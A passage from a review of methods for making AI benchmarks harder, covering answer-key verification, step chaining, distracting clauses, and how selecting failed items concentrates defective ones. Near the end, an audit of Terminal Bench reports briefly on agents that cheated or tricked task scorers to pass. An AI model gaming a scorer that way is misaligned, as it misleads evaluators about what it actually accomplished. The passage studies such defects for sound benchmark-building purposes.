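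The targets were accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, the final sets missed them by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and the designer. A random search that reused good settings missed by 8 to 21 points. The search for the right difficulty can't make the answer keys wrong, because the designer never changes the code that computes them. But Dsouza and colleagues assume that this code is correct, and a bug in it could affect every item. The method also can only produce kinds of difficulty that somebody has already built into the template.

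### Checking the finished item with code or a proof

Other safeguards check for errors after the item is written. For programming problems, *BenchEvolver* uses a brute-force program, which tries every possibility. It is slow but simple, so it is less likely to contain a subtle mistake. A language model writes it from the question, without seeing the reference program.

The pipeline then compares three answers to each public example: the output of the reference program, the output of the brute-force program, and the answer of a language model that sees only the question. A disagreement can reveal a bug or a question that doesn't match the reference program. The pipeline tries up to three times to repair the item before rejecting it.

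The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests until they become too large for it. By default, 8 of the 18 generated test inputs are large or meant to stress the solution. If the brute-force program times out on these, their expected outputs come from the reference program alone, and a mistake in that program that appears only at that size can go unnoticed.

A formal proof can cover every case. Zhou and colleagues use the proof checker Lean for this. Their pipeline works as follows:

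1. A language model rewrites the problem without solving it, and a screening step removes unclear or impossible versions.
2. Another model translates the question into a formal statement in Lean.
3. A language model compares the statement with the question three times. The item continues only if it finds them consistent each time.
4. A prover, which is a model trained to write proofs, gets up to three attempts, and Lean checks each proof.
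5. A language model copies the answer from the proof and confirms that it is the quantity the question asks for.

Lean guarantees that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the question. If the translation of Mia's problem leaves out the packs of three, Lean will accept a proof that 20 − 4 × 3 = 8, although the right answer is €2. Only language models check for this kind of mismatch.

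RePro keeps an item only if it passes the pipeline's own checks for clarity, solvability and correctness, so it is unsurprising that all the kept items met those standards. Human review provides better evidence. Reviewers found no errors in 600 of the kept items, which suggests an error rate below 0.5%. They also agreed with every automatic verdict on 1,800 items from the three earlier methods, though such complete agreement is unusual for human reviewers.

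This reliability means losing many items. The pipeline produced a verified rewrite for 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems.

### Letting a model judge the key

When neither a second program nor a proof is available, a builder can ask a language model whether the answer key is right. Cheng and colleagues check their hardened items with GPT-5, which judges five proposed answers in random order. Two are the program's answer and three are slightly altered versions of it. If the program is right, GPT-5 should mark the program's answer correct both times and the altered versions incorrect. The item passes if at least four of the five verdicts match this pattern.

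A lower threshold wouldn't work. If the program's answer is wrong and GPT-5 detects the error, it will mark all five answers incorrect, which already matches three of the expected verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues compared two thresholds on 50 AIME items that people had also judged. A false acceptance is a defective item that passes, and a false rejection is a sound item that fails.

| Expected verdicts required | False acceptances | False rejections |
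|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 14 |

The stricter rule removed one more defective item than the looser rule, but also eleven more sound ones. The looser rule was adopted, and human experts were left to catch the remaining errors. The experts initially rejected about a quarter of the hardened items that had passed, so the small test on AIME items was a poor guide to how many defects would get through.

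A separate experiment shows how unreliable a single judge can be on hard problems. It used 58 competition problems, each with one right answer and two or three wrong ones. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, judged each answer either alone or in a debate. In the debate, five copies of the model with different instructions argued for up to five rounds, and an answer needed support from at least three of them. The table shows averages over three runs.

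| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Model calls per answer | 1 | up to 25 |

The effect on a benchmark depends on how many keys are wrong to begin with. Suppose 80% are right, as with the weaker rewriting methods on MATH. At these error rates, about 8% of the accepted keys would be wrong after a single judge, and about 1% after a debate. But the debate still rejects more than a third of the right keys.

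Human experts can catch errors that all the automatic checks miss. In the VeRA audit, six reviewers with doctoral-level training solved each item without seeing the program. A senior reviewer examined disagreements and rejected any item that remained in doubt. Expert review tests the question and the key together, but it is slow, and experts can make mistakes on problems they find hard.

### How strict checks discard the hardest items

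A model judge is more likely to be wrong about a hard problem, so false rejections fall more often on hard items. They would matter less if they were random, since the builder could generate more items. Suppose each of GPT-5's verdicts on a sound item is right with probability q, independently of the others. The item then passes the four-of-five rule with probability 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ and the five-of-five rule with probability q⁵.

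| Chance that a verdict is right | Sound items that pass 4 of 5 | Sound items that pass 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 59% |
| 70% | 53% | 17% |

Both rules favour problems that GPT-5 can judge easily, and the stricter rule favours them much more strongly. Repeated verdicts on the same problem aren't really independent, so the exact numbers will differ.

Formal proof also filters out more of the hard problems. RePro kept 92% of the problems at level 1 of MATH, 76% at level 2, 74% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 34% at level 5. In a pool with equal numbers of problems at each level, this would cut the share of level-5 problems from 20% to 10%. Zhou and colleagues restore the balance by sampling until they have about 200 problems per level. However, the level-5 problems that remain are probably the easiest to prove, so the set may still be easier than it looks.

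In a trial on 30 problems from AIME 2025, none passed, because the prover was a small model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra has since settled open conjectures with proofs that Lean accepts, so a stronger prover could probably get many of these problems through.

The VeRA results suggest that checking can even reverse the effect of hardening. The table shows the average accuracy of 16 models on the original problems and on the hardened versions that passed the expert audit. The "hardest of five" column covers one rewrite per problem, chosen by GPT-5. The last column shows how many of all the rewrites initially passed the audit.

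| Source | Original problems | All rewrites | Hardest of five | Passed first audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 II | 84.9% | 68.7% | 58.6% | 90% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 59.5% | 55.0% | 73% |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 31.8% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 64% |

Rewrites meant to add difficulty made the AIME problems harder, had little effect on Beyond-AIME, and made the AMO-Bench problems easier. The AIME result overstates the added difficulty, because changing only the numbers and wording lowered scores on the full AIME 2024 set from 84.5% to 70.3%. Cheng and colleagues attribute that drop to the models' familiarity with the published problems.

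The paper gives three possible reasons for the result on AMO-Bench. First, the benchmark's builders had selected problems that strong models fail, so new problems of the same kind would tend to be easier. Second, a program has to compute each answer, which favours problems that a computer can solve by trying many cases. Third, the GPT-5 check removes problems whose answers GPT-5 can't judge. On Beyond-AIME, the check rejected 44% of the candidates whose programs had run correctly, but nobody has established how many of the rejected problems were sound.

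A model that checks the items may also gain an advantage on the benchmark. GPT-5 wrote the hardened problems, checked their answer keys, and was one of the 16 models tested. It ranked sixth on the original Beyond-AIME problems, with 68.0%, and first on the unaudited rewrites, with 77.6%. No other model gained as much, and the average hardly changed. One comparison can't rule out chance, but it would be safer to use a judge that isn't being evaluated.

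Requiring that some model solve each item has an even more direct effect. A model that solves a sound problem with probability p will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves half the time is almost always kept, one it solves 10% of the time is kept in 57% of cases, and one it solves 2% of the time is kept in 15%.

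*BenchEvolver* applies a rule of this kind when selecting problems for its final benchmark. A problem qualified if eight models solved it in between 5% and 75% of their combined attempts and human reviewers rated its quality at least 3 out of 5. Of 90 rewritten problems, 64 met both conditions. The lower limit removes problems that may be impossible, but it also removes sound problems that current models can barely solve, which would show whether the next generation has improved.

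A benchmark builder can avoid discarding valid questions, as happened in *CoDiQ*'s "Verifier Paradox", by checking the answer key without relying on whether models solve the question. If a brute-force program or a proof supports the key, the question can stay even when every model fails it. Unsolved questions without such evidence could go to human experts instead of being discarded.

### Subjects without an executable check

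Answer programs work when the answer follows from the numbers or other structured information in the question. This is true of much of competition mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues expect it to extend to reasoning about code, logic puzzles, quantitative science and planning. Lean works only when someone can state the question formally. Neither method can determine which diagnosis best fits a patient's history or how a court should read an ambiguous contract.

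Scientific programming lies in between, because an answer program exists but there is often no simple brute-force version to compare it with. *BenchEvolver* has a model write up to three solutions from the question alone, and the item passes if at least one succeeds on half of the tests. This check can show that the question leaves out something important, but the answer program and the model's solution may contain the same scientific mistake.

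Cheng and colleagues also tried their approach on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions whose answers mostly can't be computed by a program. Language models checked the answer keys of 871 variants of these questions. The average accuracy of 16 models was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. If a tenth of the variants had arbitrary wrong keys, accuracy should have dropped by several points, unless the variants were also easier. But this comparison can't detect wrong keys that most models agree with, which are also the errors a language model checking the keys is most likely to miss.

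## What added steps and constraints measure

Harder rewrites usually add steps, conditions or text. Each of these can lower scores without requiring any ability the original didn't, even when the item is sound.

### The arithmetic of chaining

If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and needs every step to reach the answer, it solves a k-step problem with probability pᵏ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this and gives an upper limit of e^(−εk), where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per step. With an error rate of 2%, a model can solve at most 37% of 50-step problems.

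The table compares a model that gets 98% of steps right with one that gets 95%. The last column shows how many items a test needs for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

| Steps | Model with p = 0.98 | Model with p = 0.95 | Gap in points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3 | 298 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 22 | 33 |
| 30 | 54.5% | 21.5% | 33 | 15 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.6% | 13 | 30 |
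| 300 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 | about 1,700 |

The gap is largest at 30 steps, although none of those steps is harder than the single step in the first row. Chaining separates the models because it moves their success rates away from 100%, where an item provides little information. With enough steps, both models nearly always fail and the gap disappears again.

Fifteen 30-step items contain 450 steps, while about 300 are enough if the builder scores each step separately. A final answer shows at most whether every step was right, so it can't give more information about p than the individual steps do. Chaining mainly helps builders who have few items or can score only final answers.

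Real models only sometimes follow the formula. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks with 5 to 50 steps, keeping the kind of step the same. One task was to track seven variables through a list of operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 98% of these problems at 5 steps and 55% at 50, close to the 94% and 52% that the formula predicts with the model's fitted p of 0.987. The formula fits DeepSeek's chat model poorly. With that model's fitted p of 0.955, it predicts 79% at 5 steps and 40% at 20, but the model solved 38% and 53%.

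Steps in different tasks are also not comparable. In another of the benchmark's tasks, each step adds an alliance or rivalry to a network of ten agents, and the model must work out all the relationships that follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on this task, but its fitted success rate fell below 50% after about five steps. A builder who counts steps would rate a 50-step variable problem as ten times as complex as a 5-step network problem, although the network problem was harder for this model.

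### Correlated errors and checking

Errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If every step has to be right, the first error decides the outcome, so only the error rate after correct steps matters. At 3.1%, a model completes 39% of 30-step chains. Using the average error rate over all steps, about 3.3%, would give 37%. Clustering therefore makes success slightly more likely than a calculation from the average rate would predict, and Chapra and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that it makes success fall faster than pᵏ.

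Errors can also cluster by item, which can matter much more. Suppose the 95% model gets every step right on half of the items and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it now solves 52% of the 30-step items instead of 21%. The 98% model solves 55% if its errors are spread evenly, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 33 points to 2. Accuracy on long chains therefore depends on how a model's errors are distributed as well as how frequent they are.

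Self-checking changes the result even more. If the model with 95% accuracy per step corrects nine in ten of its errors, its error rate per step falls to 0.5%. It then completes 61% of 100-step chains, compared with 13% for a model with 98% accuracy per step that doesn't check its work.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or over a million for 20 disks. The system asked for each move separately and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead. If each vote is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the first answer to lead by three votes is right at least 99.985% of the time. The result shows that a system built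 from unreliable steps can still complete a long chain, so scores on long chains depend heavily on whether the test allows voting, checking and retries.

### The dispute over puzzle length

The Tower of Hanoi was also at the centre of a dispute in 2025 about what long puzzles measure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write out their reasoning before answering. Beyond a certain size, accuracy on every puzzle fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

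Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. One puzzle, River Crossing, requires moving pairs of actors and agents across a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so even a perfect model would have scored zero. Lawsen also estimated that a full list of moves for Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 or 13 disks wouldn't fit into the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and several of the models usually got it right.

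Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but they pointed out that models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. A Hanoi puzzle with eight disks requires 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the output limit and suggests that models stop early, which could explain an incomplete list of moves but not a wrong move.

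Independent errors at a constant rate don't explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate was 95%, a constant error rate would give 66% on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. But nearly all the solutions it considered in its reasoning were wrong on puzzles with eight or more disks, so the error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

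Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a collapse of reasoning. They suggest that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the text influences the next word, and that the model makes a visible mistake once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c is

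1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r is a noise rate. With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. The full formula has a second parameter and fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, although it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism, but it shows that a sudden drop in accuracy can come from the gradual build-up of small errors.

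The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller boat leaves far fewer valid sequences of moves, so the solver has to search for one. Here, the tighter constraint does measure planning, while adding pairs mostly measures whether the model can keep repeating a routine. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same model still struggled at around eight disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem.

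Both sides of the dispute have a point. A program shows that a model knows the algorithm, while a list of moves shows whether it can carry out the algorithm hundreds of times without a mistake. Newer work still tends to test these abilities together. For example, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and reports a sharp collapse as solutions get longer.

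### Is reliability the intended ability?

Reliability over many steps is often worth measuring, because a difference in accuracy that is hard to see on single-step questions can determine whether a model is useful for long tasks. If steps succeed independently, a model that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task with 13 or 14 steps. At 98%, it has an even chance of completing 34 steps, and at 99.9%, almost 700.

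In realistic tasks, earlier errors can also lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a manual review of failures on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. In an estimated 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, the agent seemed to be repeating its own earlier mistakes, a problem that single-step tests would not detect.

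However, a chained benchmark represents long tasks well only if its rules match those of the tasks. Programmers and agents can run code and fix what breaks. A test that allows no checking and fails the model at its first mistake will underestimate how well the same model does when it can check and fix its work.

Chaining steps adds irrelevant difficulty when people read the score as a measure of knowledge or insight. In the table, the model that gets each step right 98% of the time fails 45% of the 30-step items. Reporting its score of 55% as "mathematical reasoning" would suggest that it doesn't understand almost half of the material.

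Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, makes a similar distinction for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Some proposed tasks are several tasks joined together, which gives the agent more chances to fail even if no part is hard. Bercovich accepts this when coordinating the parts is the ability under test, but otherwise calls such tasks "too wide" because they require many small results instead of one difficult one. An agent that completes each of 95 small goals 99% of the time will complete all 95 in 38% of runs. If an agent gets 90 goals right and misses five, Bercovich suggests checking whether the task could focus on those five.

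The essay also describes authors who make a solvable task artificially hard by deleting parts of the instructions until models fail. Others require a complicated output format, so an agent can fail by putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. Such a constraint is clear and easy to score, but these failures reflect attention to formatting.

### Irrelevant detail

Rewrites can also lower scores by adding irrelevant information. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark that varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, which Mirzadeh and colleagues, who created the benchmark, took as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

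A distracting clause adds several things at once, including text, numbers and a misleading suggestion. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separates these by testing several kinds of added clause. Two were neutral filler of the same length as the distracting clause, one with numbers and one without. Another added a calculation that the solver needed. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind lowered accuracy when models reasoned step by step.

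| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| One more necessary step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Plausible but irrelevant | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

The extra length hardly lowered scores, but a misleading clause lowered them 3 to 4.5 times as much as a real additional step. A generator rewarded for lowering scores would therefore learn to add distractions before it learned to add mathematical steps. EvolMathEval's planted shortcuts worked in much the same way as the misleading clauses.

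Qu and Gomes also traced the failures inside the models to a stage where the model chooses which operations to perform, after it has processed the problem's structure and before it fills in the numbers. Strengthening a small set of components at this stage fixed 51% of Llama's failures, compared with 19% for randomly chosen components. This suggests that many of the failures come from a specific weakness in planning under distraction. The failures aren't evidence that Llama can't reason about such problems in general, since it solved 95% of them without the clause.

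These older models don't have a separate reasoning mode, but distractors also hurt reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when distractors were present, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. The models tested were small, with Qwen3-8B scoring highest, so today's strongest models may well lose less.

Real requests often contain irrelevant information, so a benchmark can reasonably test whether a model ignores it, but it should report the result separately from mathematical ability. The two are easily mixed. For example, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a generator to write a long, distracting document that makes a problem harder without changing its answer. The answer key stays correct, but the additional failures may have nothing to do with the original subject.

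### A benchmark that lost part of its contrast

The methods so far add material around a problem. A small edit can instead change which approach the solver needs. For example, a computer can quickly determine whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that connected points always differ. With three colours, the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

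*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2NPCBench, which is built from 12 such pairs of an NP-complete problem and a similar one in P, the class of problems that have efficient algorithms. Models have to write a program for each problem. A model that reasons about a problem's structure should notice which kind it is, even when the wording doesn't help.

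To remove familiar wording, Sayeedi and colleagues built a rewriting system called AgentGAN:

1. A generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrites the problem using one or two of 11 strategies. It can move the problem to a new setting, state limits indirectly or add true conditions that don't affect the answer, for instance.
2. A set of checks decides whether the rewrite is valid. The reference program must reproduce every example, any added formal condition must hold for all the original test inputs, and a model outside the panel must solve the new version on basic tests.
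3. Another model scores the rewrite for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and natural wording. Faithfulness needs a perfect score.
4. A panel of four models attempts the accepted rewrite. If some succeed, the system looks for a shortcut they have in common and asks the generator to remove it.
5. The process repeats until every panel model has failed or the problem has gone through ten rounds.

The result was 2,114 problem statements averaging 378 words. Three students compared a sample of 480 with the originals and judged 20, or 4.2%, unfaithful. The researchers removed those 20. At that rate, nearly 70 of the unreviewed statements would also be unfaithful, too few to explain the results below.

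The table shows the average accuracy of 12 models on the original problems and on the final rewrites.

| | Original | Final rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in P | 86.0% | 56.4% | −29.6 |
| NP-complete problems | 61.4% | 41.9% | −19.5 |
| Gap | 24.6 | 14.5 | −10.1 |

The rewriting made both kinds of problem much harder, but it also shrank the gap between them, which the benchmark was built to measure, by about 40%. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap came from models recognising textbook wording in the easier problems. If so, the smaller gap is the more accurate measure.

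An added step could also explain the smaller gap. Suppose the new story requires models to first work out what the problem is, and they get this right two-thirds of the time in both classes. Accuracy would then fall from 86.0% to 57.3% in one class and from 61.4% to 40.9% in the other. The gap would shrink to 16.4 points, close to the observed 14.5, even if familiarity had contributed nothing to the original gap. The actual drops were less uniform than this assumes, though. Rewriting lowered accuracy by 48.6 points on the P version of one logic problem but by only 8.7 on the NP-complete version, while for graph colouring the NP-complete version had the larger drop.

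There is some direct evidence that reading and formatting mattered. Crashes made up an estimated 44% of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems. About half of the crashes came from malformed code, often because the program was cut off or had ordinary text mixed into it. Another 27% of crashes came from misreading the input format. Together, these two causes account for about a third of all failed test cases. In one rewrite, the story mentioned a cost limit without listing it as an input, and a model's program read three numbers from a line that contained four. Another model made the same mistake on a different rewrite of the same problem. Such failures are weak evidence of whether a model can tell an easy problem from a hard one. But the paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the original problems, so it isn't clear how many of these errors the rewriting caused.

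The strongest models seem to have coped well with the extra reading. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of all the P statements, so rewriting can't have lowered its score there by more than a few points on average. It solved 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. That gap is still large, and reading load is unlikely to explain it.

The size of the narrowing is uncertain. Across all 2,114 statements, the models averaged 63.8% on P problems and 35.4% on NP-complete problems, a gap of 28.4 points. The 35.4% is lower than both the original 61.4% and the final 41.9%, which is odd for an average that includes the rounds in between. The two comparisons probably use different sets of statements or weight them differently, which may also affect how much the gap appears to shrink.

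### Tests that tell the causes apart

A benchmark builder can measure how much of the difficulty comes from chaining by scoring each step separately, giving the model the correct state before each one so that earlier mistakes can't affect it. If the model gets 98% of these steps right, it should complete about 55% of the 30-step chains. If it completes only 40%, the 15-point gap comes from something that happens only in long chains, such as losing track of the current state.

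Recording where and how a chain first goes wrong also helps. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the solution strategy for two puzzles and requires both the next move and the resulting state, which separates choosing a wrong move from misapplying a correct one. In the variable-tracking task by Chapra and colleagues, 69.5% of failures broke a rule about reassigning variables, so a low score reflects poor bookkeeping more than poor arithmetic. They also found that 14.5% of correct final answers followed a wrong intermediate step. Scoring only the final answer can therefore overstate a model's reliability as well as understate its knowledge.

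The builder can separate the effect of length from that of content by padding the original item with neutral text until it is as long as the rewrite. This matters because common complexity measures can closely track word count, as Doleh and colleagues' scores did. For P2NPCBench, padding the textbook version to 378 words would show how much length alone lowers accuracy. Adding the textbook name to the rewritten version would test whether accuracy depends on recalling the known problem. If accuracy recovered, the models could read the story but hadn't recognised the problem. If it stayed low, the models more likely had trouble reading the story or writing the program.

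Comparing pairs of items that differ in only one respect also makes the results more precise. Suppose a model attempts 200 originals and their rewrites. It solves only the original in 30 pairs and only the rewrite in 10, so its success rate is 10 points lower on the rewrites. The standard error of that difference is 3.1 points. It would be 4.3 points with two unrelated sets of 200 items and success rates of 80% and 70%, because some of the difference could come from one set having harder problems.

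Finally, the builder can check whether models fail for the intended reason, which Bercovich calls "crux alignment". Before running the test, the builder writes down what should make the item hard. If most models fail because of something else, the item is hard for the wrong reason, even if its answer key is correct and it separates models well. A rewrite of the three-colour problem passes this check if models fail by choosing an algorithm that works only for two colours, but not if they fail by miscounting the numbers on the first line.

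## Questions that are hard because they are defective

One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key gives 150, but the right answer is 240. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced this error to the original dataset. Models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the question's measured difficulty is very high.

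When Yuan, Ruan and colleagues built MMGist from 18 image-understanding benchmarks, they looked for wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and scorers that reject correct answers because of rounding, synonyms or formatting. Another GSM8K item is ambiguous. The first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, but $105 if the price keeps doubling.

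All 12 models that Yuan, Ruan and colleagues used failed 695 of the 23,250 questions. Reviewers confirmed a defect in only 27.8% of these, or about 193. Checking only unanimous failures would also have missed most defects, because at most one in eight of the 1,569 defective questions the researchers removed was one that every model had failed. They found the rest by also flagging questions on which the models agreed on an answer other than the key, split between several answers, or often gave responses the scorer couldn't read. These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 questions left after earlier filters. Five language models judged the flagged questions, and human experts reviewed those that at least three of the five considered defective.

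### Why selecting for failure collects defects

Suppose 5% of a pool of 1,000 items are defective, and models fail 90% of the defective items and 20% of the sound ones. They fail 45 defective items and 190 sound ones, so 19% of the failed items are defective. Better models that fail only 5% of the sound items, or about 48, still fail 45 defective ones. Now 49% of the failed items are defective, although the pool is the same.

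In general, if δ is the defective share of the pool, and models fail a share f_D of the defective items and f_S of the sound ones, the defective share of the failed items is

δf_D / (δf_D + (1 − δ)f_S)

The table shows this share for f_D = 90%.

| Defective items in the pool | Models fail 20% of sound items | Models fail 5% of sound items | Models fail 1% of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
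| 5% | 19% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% | 96% |

The last row is realistic for unchecked rewrites, because the weakest rewriting method that Zhou and colleagues tested on MATH produced wrong answer keys for about 20% of questions.

Rewriting an item until models fail it has the same effect as picking failed items from a pool. If each new version has a 5% chance of being defective and the loop stops at the first failure, the final item has a 19% chance of being defective for the weaker models and a 49% chance for the better ones. Checking each version before the models attempt it lowers the chance of a defect, but the check has to be stricter when the models can solve more of the sound items.

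### The effect measured on ImageNet

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many mislabelled images such a filter selects from the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs, each labelled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. People have relabelled these photographs since their release, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers fail.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels |
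|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Only 11% of the remaining images were hard in the way a benchmark builder would want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming a different one.

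One classifier's failure on an image multiplies the odds that the image's label is wrong by about 3, but 66 failures together multiply them by only about 12.5. If the classifiers failed independently, two or three failures would have roughly that effect, and a handful would make the label almost certainly wrong. The effect grows much more slowly because the classifiers misclassify many of the same correctly labeled images.

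When the models are strong, filtering for difficulty can produce a subset with a high proportion of mislabelled items, even if the original dataset had few. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. When Guo applied the strictest filters using the most accurate classifiers, only 13 to 36 images remained, and about half of them were mislabelled. These classifiers made so few mistakes on correctly labelled images that the few wrong labels accounted for a large share of their failures.

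ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark, used a filter of this kind. It kept images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. The relabelling is conclusive for 5,464 of those, and 32% of the 5,464 have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts.

The other half comes from sources such as sketches and photographs of household objects, which nobody had relabelled. Only one annotator checked a small sample of 200 of these, without seeing any model's answers, and could decide on 143, of which 41% had a wrong label. Guo's estimate for the whole benchmark is 36%, which may be too low because the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers.

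Selecting items that models fail doesn't always fill a benchmark with errors. In ImageNet-A, another set of images that classifiers get wrong, the same annotator found wrong labels in 10% of 140 images, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. After filtering, its builders had people select clear images of single objects. They also let the classifier choose among only 200 classes, which removed many images without concentrating the errors. AdVQA, a set of visual questions that had fooled models, has fewer disputed answers than the ordinary benchmark Guo compared it with (10.5% against 19.2%). This may be because its builders removed questions that annotators considered invalid.

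A benchmark can also stay hard after the errors are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed and kept the 444 that both relabellings agreed showed only the labelled class. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% on the filtered images to only 44% on the verified ones. But a benchmark builder would have to discard more than 90% of the filtered images to get this verified set.

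### Tasks that no agent solves

Tasks for AI agents can be defective in more ways than short-answer questions, because they also need a working software environment and a program that checks the result. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the production record of the third version of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The record covers 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, including runs of each task author's reference solution and runs in which agents were free to cheat.

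No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers ran each one through the checks below in order and assigned it to the first category that applied.

| Check | Category | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems cause at least half of the agents' failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| There is hard evidence that cheating can pass the scorer | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
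| The author's solution passed every recorded run | Certified unsolved | 78 |
| None of these applies | Solvability unknown | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 zero scores, or 21%, therefore involved a visible problem in the task or its environment. In one extreme case, the task pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. The task iron-codex also appears on a leaderboard as 0%, but its author's solution works, and the 33 unsuccessful attempts had a median length of about 275,000 tokens.

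Even the "certified" label is a weak guarantee. The reference solution ran only once for 53 of the 78 certified tasks, and the other 25 have two or more successful runs. The label also doesn't show that the scorer would accept a different correct solution, or that agents failed at the part that was meant to be hard, since some spent most of their time installing software. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that certification doesn't prove a task is intrinsically hard.

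The record also includes 555 proposed tasks that never entered the benchmark. A language model read the review discussions and assigned each task a main reason for rejection. Agents passed 64% of their runs on tasks that reviewers had rejected as too easy, but only 17% on ambiguous tasks and 18% on broken or unstable ones. Builders of hard benchmarks hope for pass rates below 20%, so the ambiguous and broken tasks would have looked attractive on pass rate alone. Agents passed 41% of their runs on tasks whose scorers they could trick. Such defects make a task easier, so a search for tasks that agents fail will tend to miss them.

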